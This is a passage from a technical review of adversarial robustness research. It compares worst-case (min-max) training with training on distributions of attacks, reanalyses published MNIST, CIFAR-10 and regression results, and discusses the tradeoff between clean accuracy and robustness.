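| Mixture of attacks | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Learned attacker only | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
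| Learned attacker, half clean inputs | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Under PGD, the undefended network's accuracy falls to 6%. This agrees with *Attacking Bayes*, which found that plain PGD breaks Bayesian networks, so a posterior over the parameters does not protect a network by itself. Averaged training raises accuracy under PGD to as much as 70%, while adversarial training reaches only 14% and also lowers clean accuracy by nine points.

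The combined attack does less damage than PGD in every row, probably because half of its steps serve a different aim. The combined attack matters more for tasks that use the network's uncertainty. To test one, Arce and colleagues mixed the digits with pictures of clothing, discarded the half of the images with the most uncertain predictions, and measured accuracy on the rest. The attacker tried to raise the network's uncertainty on digits and lower it on clothes. The mixture network and the network trained half on a learned attacker did best at every attack strength.

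Arce and colleagues also tested their deployed defense, which infers the original image. Its better version was 81% accurate under PGD, higher than any of the trained networks, and 89% accurate on clean digits. That lead is provisional until someone tries an attack that accounts for the inference step, since such attacks broke the published defense that cleaned images before classifying them.

They also claim that training on a distribution can protect a network against "entirely different attack modalities". The MNIST evidence for this is modest, because all the test attacks follow gradients inside a Euclidean ball and the mixture already includes attacks that raise the entropy. The networks trained on noisy one-step attacks were never trained on an entropy attack, and with half clean inputs they still classified 93% of digits correctly under one. But the undefended network classified 89%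 correctly, so there was little to protect against. The mixture's performance against larger attacks is better evidence. Training on it used gradient steps of length 1 and still gave 70% accuracy against PGD with a budget of 2.

### Wine, buildings and houses

The same comparison gives less uniform results on regression tasks, where the network predicts a number. Arce and colleagues used small networks to predict wine quality, the energy efficiency of buildings and California house prices. The table shows the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical size of a mistake, on clean inputs and under PGD with a budget of 2.

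| Training | Wine, clean | Wine, PGD | Energy, clean | Energy, PGD | California, clean | California, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.75 | 15.19 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.74 | 1.09 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Learned attacker, half clean inputs | 0.79 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

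On the wine data, the attack multiplies the undefended network's error by 20 but raises the error of the network trained against a learned attacker by only 14%. Averaged training also does better on the energy data, although the clean errors there vary so much between test sets that they are weak evidence for ranking the methods on clean data.

On the California data, by contrast, the mixture network does worse than the undefended one under PGD, with an error of 0.52 against 0.43. It does better only under the combined attack, with 0.63 against 0.76. The learned attacker slightly reduces error under PGD but raises clean error from 0.20 to 0.33. Adversarial training produces an error of 1.69 under PGD, about four times that of the undefended network.

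That last figure is a reason to doubt the baseline. Min-max training is meant to find the parameters with the lowest worst-case loss, and it could have chosen the undefended network's parameters. If it had worked, its worst-case loss on the training data could not have been much higher than the undefended network's. The ranking can change on test data when the losses are close, but a fourfold difference suggests that the training failed.

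### A baseline that fails at its own task

For adversarial training, Arce and colleagues combine clean inputs in each batch with copies altered by a single gradient step, rather than using the multi-step PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. This is a reasonable comparison for their noisy one-step method because the two differ mainly in the noise. However, it approximates the min-max objective poorly, since one step can fall far short of the inner maximum.

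The objective of this training is the average of the loss on clean MNIST digits and the loss on digits attacked in one step. The published test losses give an approximate value of that average for each network, which allows a simple check of how well the training went.

| Training | Clean loss | Loss under one-step attack | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.12 | 6.95 | 3.54 |
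| Adversarial training, half clean inputs | 2.82 | 7.68 | 5.25 |
| Noisy one-step attacks, half clean inputs | 0.37 | 1.70 | 1.04 |

By this measure, adversarial training made the network worse at the task it was trained for than no defense would have. The network trained on noisy attacks does about five times better on the baseline's own training objective. The baseline's clean loss is 2.82, which is worse than the 2.30 it would get by giving every digit a probability of 10%, even though it classifies 87% of the digits correctly. Its loss is this high because it is extremely confident when it is wrong. If the correctly classified digits added nothing to the loss, the other 13% would have an average loss of about 22, which corresponds to giving the right digit a probability below one in a billion.

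The check is approximate because the losses come from test images and the attacks in training may have been smaller than 2, but these details probably don't explain such a wide gap. The reported standard deviations don't rule out poor training, because they describe variation over three test sets, and a badly trained network can fail on all three by similar amounts.

So the 53-point gap between 14% and 67% under PGD mostly reflects the difference between a training run that worked and one that failed. Arce and colleagues attribute the gap to their probabilistic formulation. The noise may well have caused it, but it could have done so by stabilizing training rather than by representing uncertainty about the attacker.

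### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail in a well-known way, which Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter called catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). The network's accuracy under multi-step attacks rises for a while, then drops to nearly zero within about one pass through the training data. Its accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or even improves during the drop.

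The network has learned to make the one-step search fail. Its loss surface bends so sharply near each training image that the gradient at the image no longer leads to damaging inputs. A single step then reaches a harmless input and the training loss is low, but several smaller steps still find inputs that the network misclassifies. Dong and colleagues report a clear case on CIFAR-10, where a network trained against one-step attacks has 79.9% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and 0.1% under 20 steps of PGD.

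Wong and colleagues found that starting the search at a random point in the ball, instead of at the clean image, usually prevents this failure and adds little computation. One step is then about as effective for training as PGD. The failure can return with larger perturbation budgets. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), Pau de Jorge and colleagues avoided it by adding stronger noise to the image before the gradient step and not clipping the result back into the ball. They used the noise to fix one-step training and did not model the attacker's aims or knowledge.

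The noisy attack of Arce and colleagues also leaves its noise unclipped, so the same repair may account for much of its success. But their attack adds the noise after the gradient step and still takes the gradient at the clean image. Their baseline also doesn't show the usual pattern of catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists one-step attacks but collapses under PGD. It has only 44% accuracy under one-step attacks, so it never learned to withstand even those. Some other failure of training seems more likely, perhaps together with catastrophic overfitting.

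The noise could also help because training on random noise makes a network's output smoother, even though such noise is a weak attack. The noise may also be larger than it looks. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel has a typical Euclidean length of $\sqrt{784}\,\sigma = 28\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is 2.8, more than the attacker's whole budget. According to the appendix, even the unattacked half of the one-step batches contains noise.

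The published comparison lacks two controls that would separate these explanations: a network trained on the noise alone and a one-step network with a random start.

A published result can serve as a rough substitute for a third control, multi-step PGD training. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh trained an MNIST network only on attacks found by multi-step search in a Euclidean ball of radius 2. It correctly classified roughly 70% of digits under Euclidean attacks of this size and about 98% of clean digits. These results resemble the mixture's, but the network and the test attacks were different, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. It does suggest that 14% is very low for adversarial training.

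### Abram against a working baseline

Ding and colleagues also compare their method with one-step training, but use the random-start version that Wong and colleagues recommend. Their algorithm, Abram, trains against attacks sampled with probability proportional to exp(γ × loss). Its basic version uses 128 candidate perturbations for one image at a time. Because this is slow and the gradients vary a lot, they add a mini-batch version in which each of 128 images gets a single perturbation.

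On MNIST, with a test budget of 0.1 per pixel, the basic version had 92.4% accuracy on clean images and 78.2% under PGD. The mini-batch version reached 99.3% and 95.9%, and one-step training reached 99.4% and 98.9%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and an 18-layer network, the difference was much larger.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Mini-batch Abram | One-step training with random start |
|---|---|---|
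| Clean | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| PGD | 11.2% | 43.7% |
| Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size | 11.2% | 43.7% |
| Wasserstein attack, which moves brightness between pixels | 58.0% | 55.3% |
| Sampled Bayesian attack | 62.5% | 55.8% |

Abram is more accurate under the last two attacks, but neither attack lowers either network's accuracy much. Its lead is mostly the ten-point lead it already had on clean images. The sampled attack uses γ = 0.001, which makes the attack density almost uniform, so it is effectively a test against random noise. On MNIST, where γ was 1,000 and the attack should in theory have been close to the worst case, it did not lower any network's accuracy. The sampler evidently failed to find the damaging inputs that PGD found.

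Both methods were also tested against the Carlini and Wagner attack, and Abram's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 19.0%. The 62.6% reported for one-step training is probably a mistake, because it is higher than the same network's clean accuracy and the same number appears for MNIST.

These results fit the earlier arithmetic about sampling in high dimensions, since Ding and colleagues trained with γ = 1, where the sampled attacks can still be close to noise. In the journal version, they repeat their conclusion that Abram is overall weaker than "classical optimisation-based heuristics". Their experiment gives reason to be wary of distributions that put too little weight on the worst inputs, but it used only one setting of γ, and higher values might give better results.

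### A learned distribution against multi-step training

The best evidence for training on a distribution comes from Dong and colleagues, because they compare it with ordinary multi-step PGD training. Their main method fits a spread-out distribution of damaging perturbations around each image. They test the networks with six attacks and count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all six. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

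| Data | PGD training, clean | PGD training, all attacks | Learned distribution, clean | Learned distribution, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.9% | 48.3% | 86.9% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.5% | 24.5% | 62.7% | 27.1% |
| SVHN | 95.1% | 73.4% | 95.7% | 75.6% |

The gain is between two and three points each time, and it does not seem to come from hiding the gradients. Under an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, the CIFAR-10 network was 56.3% accurate, compared with 54.4% for the PGD-trained network. Both networks were less accurate under attacks with full access, as expected if their gradients are informative.

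Extra computation can't fully explain the gain either. The main version draws five perturbations at each step, but the version that uses a second network to produce the distribution draws only one per image and still reached 50.0% on CIFAR-10.

Dong and colleagues also varied the reward for spread. Increasing it made the attacks more varied and the trained networks more robust, but past a certain level robustness fell again. This supports the idea that spread is useful in itself and suggests that the amount needs tuning, which is expected if too much spread turns the attack into noise.

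The learned distribution's advantage over PGD training shrinks when the baseline is stronger. In the original comparison, PGD training reached 49.4% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, and the learned distribution reached 51.7%. Another group had improved PGD training by stopping it earlier and choosing a suitable penalty on large weights. When Dong and colleagues used those settings and a larger network for both methods, PGD training reached 54.2% and the learned distribution 55.0%, so about two thirds of the gain disappeared. These changes raised PGD training's accuracy by 4.8 points, compared with the 2.3 points the learned distribution had originally added. When combined with TRADES, a training loss with separate terms for clean accuracy and for stability under attack, the distribution added 1.6 points to the accuracy under all attacks, at the setting that favored robustness.

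The results also show that the choice of test attack can change which defense looks best. Under 20 steps of PGD, feature scattering had 70.9% accuracy, about 20 points higher than any other method in the main comparison. Under an attack on the network's internal features, its accuracy was 37.5%, lower than that of PGD training. Arce and colleagues used only PGD and its close relatives in their MNIST tests, so their results could also look different under other attacks.

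This success is little evidence for forecasting an attacker, because the learned distribution isn't a forecast. Of the methods compared with a competent baseline, the one closest to the worst case did slightly better than the baseline, and the one closest to random noise did much worse.

### Results with less detail

In the abstract of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, Ye and Zhu claim "superiority" over existing adversarial training. One conference reviewer, summarizing the tests on clothing images and traffic signs, called the method slightly better than the baselines. Another saw little improvement in two of the plots and slightly worse results for small attacks. A third considered the results impossible to reproduce because several of the algorithm's settings were missing. Ye and Zhu averaged over only five samples of the network's parameters and suggested that more would help.

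The malware test of Gallego and colleagues, described earlier, used a deployed defense and a multinomial regression, so it isn't evidence about training a neural network on an attack distribution.

### Averaging over kinds of attack

An attack distribution can also cover different kinds of attack, such as small changes to every pixel and large changes to a few. Tramèr and Boneh compared two ways to train against several kinds at once. In both, the developer searches for the worst input of each kind for every image, then trains on either the average of the resulting losses or the largest one. Training on the average corresponds to an attacker who chooses each kind equally often and finds the worst input of that kind.

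Training on the average loss and training on the largest loss gave similar results. On both MNIST and CIFAR10, the share of images that withstood every kind of attack was roughly two percentage points higher with training on the largest loss. Training on the average had no clear benefit even when the test also averaged over the attacks. Both networks were less robust to each kind of attack than a network trained only on that kind.

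This test isolates the choice between an average and a maximum better than the other experiments because the searches are the same for both networks and neither has a broken baseline. The result is easy to understand, since both rules train the network on strong attacks of every kind and differ only in how much a less damaging kind counts. The difference might be larger if the defender knew that one kind of attack was rare, but Tramèr and Boneh gave all kinds equal weight.

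### Where worst-case training has got to

The numbers in most of these papers are far below what worst-case training has since achieved. Researchers now usually test with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies it to published networks so that their results are comparable.

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released was 44.9% accurate under all the attacks that Dong and colleagues tried, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same budget, and nearly 94% on clean images, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their networks were much larger and trained on many additional images from a generative model, but the training still used the most damaging perturbations that a search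 could find.

The suites differ, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough measure of progress. But the improvement of almost 30 points from scale and data is far larger than the one or two points that a learned distribution added to well-tuned PGD training. The distribution might still help at the larger scale, or it might add nothing if its benefit comes from variety that the extra images already supply.

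The same choice arises when developers train language models against attacks. An attacker writes a prompt to make the model produce something it should refuse, and no small ball contains all such prompts. Developers therefore often train on a large, changing collection of attacks, which is a kind of averaged training. In *HarmBench* (2024), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues trained a model on a pool of prompts that one gradient-based search kept updating. The model became very resistant to that search but less resistant to attacks that worked differently, and they suggested that training might need several diverse attacks. Other researchers return to the min-max objective by searching for the worst change within a ball around the model's internal activations. This work suggests that variety matters, but it doesn't show whether training on the average or the maximum over the same attacks would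 work better.

### The missing comparison

A defender can use a single parameter setting or a posterior over parameters, and with either one can search for the worst-case attack or use a distribution of attacks. The experiments cover all four combinations, but in different papers.

| Attack in training | One parameter setting | Distribution over parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Worst input that a search finds | Mądry and colleagues | *Adv-BNN* |
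| Distribution of attacks | Dong and colleagues, Ding and colleagues | Arce and colleagues, *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* |

The upper right combination is the baseline that Arce and colleagues most needed. *Adv-BNN* (2018) trains a Bayesian network on the min-max objective and reports a 14% improvement in accuracy over ordinary adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 0.035. If that result holds up, a posterior over the parameters can help even when the defender treats the attack as a point mass. The result needs careful testing, because a network with random parameters can appear robust when the attacker doesn't average over the randomness.

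A convincing experiment would train all four combinations with the same architecture, perturbation budget and amount of computation. Worst-case training would use multi-step PGD, and one more network would be trained on noise alone. The tests would include AutoAttack, adapted to networks with random parameters, as well as attacks larger than the training budget and kinds of attack not used in training any of the networks. Testing the claim behind adversarial risk analysis would also require attackers with limited knowledge and realistic aims, and defenders who sometimes forecast those attackers' behavior incorrectly. None of the papers discussed here comes close to this design, so the benefit of averaging over attacks has not been measured in the setting for which its advocates recommend it.

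## Whether averaging costs less clean accuracy

Averaged training could be worthwhile even if it made networks no more robust, provided it lost less accuracy on ordinary inputs. Its supporters often expect it to. Min-max training sacrifices clean accuracy to defend against the most damaging perturbation in the ball, which may never occur. Averaging gives that perturbation less weight, so it should sacrifice less accuracy. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) call adversarial training overly conservative because a few rare perturbations can determine the result. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) note that a self-driving car will mostly encounter ordinary street signs, so its designer may forgo robustness if it makes the car worse at reading them.

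### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

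With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on the weak features. An attacker who may change every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift each weak feature's mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that the average of the weak features has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same attack barely changes the strong feature.

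The theorem states that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

which is $19\delta$ for $p = 0.95$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The number comes from inputs where the strong feature contradicts the weak ones. If we treat the pooled weak features as always right on clean data, these conflicts make up 5% of clean inputs. A classifier that gets at most 1% of all clean inputs wrong must therefore follow the weak features in at least four fifths of the conflicts. After the attack, conflicts make up 95% of inputs, and the weak features point to the wrong label. Attacked conflicts look the same as clean ones to the classifier, so it classifies at most a fifth of them correctly, or 19% of all inputs. In the other 5%, all the features point to the wrong label.

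A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. More data would not remove the conflict, because it comes from the distribution itself.

### How common attacks have to be

Which classifier is better depends on how often attacks occur. If each input has probability $w$ of having been attacked, the accurate classifier gets at most $(99 - 80w)\%$ of inputs right, and the robust one gets 95%. The upper bound for the accurate classifier falls to 95% at $w = 4/80 = 5\%$, so the robust classifier is better when attacks are more common than that.

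This threshold doesn't depend on the choice of 99%. For a classifier at the limit set by the theorem, overall accuracy is

$$(1-w)(1-\delta) + 19w\delta = 1 - w - \delta(1 - 20w).$$

At $w = 5\%$ this is 95% for every $\delta$. Below 5%, the best choice is $\delta = 0$, which gives up all robustness. Above 5%, it is the fully robust classifier with $\delta = 0.05$. No intermediate $\delta$ is strictly better than both.

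The prior probability of an attack therefore matters a great deal, but the min-max objective doesn't include one. It also matters how bad each kind of mistake is for the defender. If a mistake on an attacked input is ten times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls from 5% to about 0.5%.

The same calculation applies to real networks. In the CIFAR10 results of Mądry and colleagues, PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%. The PGD-trained network makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 16% of inputs are attacked. Few image classifiers face so many attacks, although one that filters fraud or spam might. The defender also can't assume that $w$ is fixed, because an undefended network may attract attackers.

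Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors in a way that fits this reasoning. Robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get the classifier to mislabel, is the sum of two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

Natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lies within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push the input across. If a defender expects a searching attacker with probability $w$ and an unaltered input otherwise, her expected error is

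$$(1-w)R_{\text{nat}} + wR_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + wR_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The proper weight on boundary error is the probability of attack. Ordinary training sets this weight to 0, and min-max training sets it to 1.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and labels that alternate in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier with no natural error has a robust error of 100%, because every input is close to a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%. The constant classifier makes fewer errors only if more than half of inputs are attacked.

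Their training method, TRADES, replaces both kinds of error with smooth losses. Let $f(x)$ be a score whose sign gives the predicted label, and let $\phi$ be a loss that falls as its argument rises. TRADES minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalizes changes in the network's output inside the ball, without using the correct label. In the striped example, a large $\lambda$ leads to the accurate classifier and a small one to the constant classifier. A defender can't simply set $1/\lambda$ to her probability of attack, because the smooth losses aren't error rates. She can, however, train with several values of $\lambda$ and compare the results.

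Yang and colleagues report results on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs from some of ImageNet's classes. Raising the weight on the stability term from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 88.9% and raised accuracy under PGD from 79.9% to 82.1%. The higher weight improves overall accuracy only if at least 60% of inputs are attacked.

### Is the conflict inherent?

In both the striped task and the task of Tsipras and colleagues, different classes can come very close together. Yang and colleagues checked whether this also happens with real images. They measured the maximum-norm distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

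| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions. Apart from these, every distance is at least three times the attack radius, and twice the radius is enough for a perfectly robust classifier to exist. If all classes are at least $2r$ apart, an image altered by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods.

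This is a good reply to the claim that the theorem describes photographs. But the nearest-class rule needs the distance to every image that could belong to a class, which no training set provides. Tsipras and colleagues had also anticipated part of the reply, writing that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, the best networks may still rely on features that an attacker can change, and robust training would lower their accuracy by preventing them from using those features.

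*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists but is harder to learn than a perfectly accurate one. The sign of one fragile feature always gives the label, so a learner can use it to find a perfectly accurate linear classifier. The other features also determine the label, and small perturbations can't hide their values, so a classifier that uses them can be perfectly robust. But learning how they determine the label takes more data.

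Real networks seem to have this problem. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that was about 93% accurate under PGD on its training images and 44% accurate on test images. The network had enough capacity to fit its training images robustly, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images, compared with 93.8% on test images for an ordinary network.

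They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it generalizes better. On SVHN, dropout raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both improved, the original network's results were not the best achievable. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and with ordinary adversarial training on that dataset, dropout raised clean accuracy but slightly reduced robustness.

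Adversarial training can raise or lower clean accuracy depending on the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised clean accuracy when they had few training images, most clearly on MNIST, because the attacked images acted as extra data. With more images the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

Ordinary networks may simply improve faster than robust ones at first, so this doesn't mean that more data makes robust networks worse. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses extra images to narrow the gap. An ordinary network labels them, and the robust network learns to match those labels on the clean images while keeping its output stable under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues later went much further, using many generated images in worst-case training to recover most of the eight points of clean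 accuracy that PGD training had lost in 2017.

### Between the average and the worst case

Some researchers have looked for an objective between the two extremes. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, raise the loss to a power before averaging:

$$\|L\|_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q = 1$, this objective is the average loss over random perturbations. As $q$ grows, large losses dominate, and the objective approaches the largest loss in the ball. For two equally likely attacks with losses of 0.11 and 2.30, the objective is 1.20 at $q = 1$, 1.63 at $q = 2$ and 2.15 at $q = 10$.

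For large $q$, a few damaging perturbations determine $\|L\|_q$, and uniform random draws nearly always miss them. Rice and colleagues therefore draw perturbations with probability proportional to $L^t$ and raise $t$ gradually from 0 to $q$, so the draws start out uniform and then concentrate where the loss is high. The geometric mean of the losses along the way estimates $\|L\|_q$. Each draw takes several gradient steps, in which the perturbation moves with momentum and reflects off the boundary of the ball. They developed this objective mainly to measure robustness, and they acknowledge that the number of steps makes training on it computationally demanding.

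Robey and colleagues instead let the network fail on a small fraction $\rho$ of the ball. They want to minimize the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most that fraction. This is hard to optimize, so they train on an upper bound called conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations:

$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\max(0,\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \alpha)\big]\Big\}.$$

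For each image, the algorithm draws random perturbations, adjusts $\alpha$ until about a fraction $\rho$ of the losses lie above it, and updates the network to reduce the losses above $\alpha$. It doesn't search for damaging perturbations, so it takes less computation than PGD training. The objective is a form of distributionally robust optimization. It equals the largest expected loss over attack distributions whose density never exceeds $1/\rho$ times that of the random perturbations.

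The bound can rank classifiers differently from the original aim. The earlier classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 99% of the ball and 0.01 on the other 1%. With $\rho = 10\%$, the original aim excludes the bad 1% and gives a loss of 0.01. The bound, which is the conditional value at risk, is 0.47, so it ranks this classifier below the one that is 90% confident everywhere, as min-max training would.

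On CIFAR-10, they compared these methods with ordinary and adversarial training. The last column gives the share of test images that a network classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training objective | Clean | PGD | Correct under 99% of random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Average over random perturbations | 94.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
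| Soft maximum | 93.2% | 8.9% | 76.5% |
| Power of the loss, as in Rice and colleagues | 85.1% | 3.2% | 74.8% |
| Conditional value at risk | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |
| Largest loss, by PGD | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |

Conditional value at risk keeps almost all the clean accuracy and does best against random perturbations, but under PGD it is no better than ordinary training. Its random draws almost never include the damaging perturbations, so training on even the worst draws gives little protection against an attacker who searches for damaging ones. On MNIST, its accuracy under PGD was 26%, compared with 94% for PGD training.

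Rice and colleagues' method lost nine points of clean accuracy and gained almost no protection against PGD. Robey and colleagues ran it for comparison with their own method and chose its settings by cross-validation, so its inventors might have gotten better results. Still, the result shows that an objective between the average and the worst case need not give results between those of the two extremes.

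### How weak a requirement can be

Robey and colleagues also prove that probabilistic robustness adds almost no error in high dimensions. They consider two classes that follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and variance 1 in every direction, and perturbations drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$. For any fixed $\rho$ above zero, the gap between the best probabilistically robust error of a linear classifier and the best possible clean error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the dimension $d$ grows, while the corresponding gap for worst-case robustness doesn't shrink.

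The reason is that in a ball with 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, 99% of random perturbations push the input toward a given boundary by less than 4.2% of $\varepsilon$, while an attacker who chooses the direction can push it by the full $\varepsilon$. If the means lie at a distance of 2 from the boundary and $\varepsilon = 1$, the clean error is 2.3%, the error when the network must withstand 99% of random perturbations is 2.5%, and the worst-case error is 15.9%.

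If both classes are equally common, the same classifier is best by all three standards, so worst-case training wouldn't reduce clean accuracy. If one class makes up only 10% of inputs, the worst-case classifier favors the common class more strongly and loses about 0.7 points of clean accuracy. The theorem therefore mainly shows that the requirement is weak, and it doesn't show that averaging gives a better tradeoff between clean accuracy and protection against a searching attacker.

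*It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) identifies further problems in the formulation, which it calls "geometric pathologies." It proposes a corrected version and analyzes how both versions move between ordinary and adversarial training. The original definition for counting errors is odd because it uses only the share of perturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A mislabeled clean image can therefore count as a success if nearly all its neighbors receive the right label.

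*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on a larger scale, with 229 networks, seven datasets and 13 training methods. Adversarial training usually withstood even random perturbations better than methods designed for them. The specialized methods kept higher clean accuracy, and their performance dropped less from training to test data. A hybrid that adapts adversarial training to random perturbations combined the advantages of both but took longer to train.

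This seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 table, where conditional value at risk did best against random perturbations. The results may differ partly because the measures count different things. The PGD-trained network had 84.4% clean accuracy, so it could hardly score much higher in the last column, but its score there was 98% of its clean accuracy. The ratio was 94% for conditional value at risk and 84% for ordinary training. Adversarial training made the network's answers more stable, but conditional value at risk started with more correct answers. A measure that counted only changes from a correct clean prediction would favor adversarial training.

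*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) also reports that training on random perturbations gives almost no robustness to worst-case attacks, and that training on risk measures such as conditional value at risk struggles to remain competitive against them. The paper's method generates attacks with Langevin dynamics, which moves the attack distribution back toward damaging inputs.

### When averaging costs more

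Averaging doesn't always preserve clean performance better than adversarial training, even when both methods use the same ball. In an invented counterexample, a defender fits the line $y = \theta x$ to two noise-free data points, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. She uses squared loss, and the attacker may change $x$ by up to $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The perfect clean fit is $\theta = 1$.

For $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the worst perturbation moves $x$ toward zero, and the largest loss at either point is

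$$\big(1 - \theta + 0.5\,\theta\big)^2 = (1 - 0.5\,\theta)^2.$$

The largest loss falls as $\theta$ rises to 1. Above 1, the worst perturbation moves $x$ away from zero, and the largest loss is $(1.5\,\theta - 1)^2$, which increases with $\theta$. Min-max training therefore yields $\theta = 1$ and keeps the perfect fit.

Averaging over uniform noise between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ gives

$$(\theta - 1)^2 + \theta^2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} = (\theta - 1)^2 + \frac{\theta^2}{12}.$$

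With averaging, the minimum is at $\theta = 12/13 \approx 0.92$, so the clean squared loss is about 0.006 instead of zero. The worst-case loss also rises, from 0.25 to 0.29.

Near $\theta = 1$, lowering $\theta$ slightly has almost no effect on the clean squared loss but reduces the average damage from noise, so averaging always shrinks the slope a little. The worst-case defender, however, loses more than she gains by lowering $\theta$, because each 0.01 decrease raises the clean error by 0.01 and reduces the attacker's extra damage by only 0.005.

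With a larger ball, the order reverses. At $\varepsilon = 1.1$, the attacker can push $x$ past zero, so min-max training returns $\theta = 0$, with a clean loss of 1. Averaging returns $\theta = 0.71$, with a clean loss of 0.08. Which method preserves more clean accuracy therefore depends on the loss, the data and the size of the ball.

### What else raises clean accuracy

A network trained on a distribution of attacks may have high clean accuracy because its training data includes unattacked examples or because the attacks are weaker, rather than because of the averaging. Either change would also raise clean accuracy in the regression example, where leaving half the data clean moves the slope from 0.92 to 0.96 and halving the noise range moves it to 0.98.

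In the MNIST experiments of Arce and colleagues, including clean examples in training raised clean accuracy from 84% to 96% with noisy one-step attacks and from 59% to 96% with a learned attacker. Without clean examples, both networks were less accurate on clean digits than even the poorly trained min-max baseline, whose batches were half clean.

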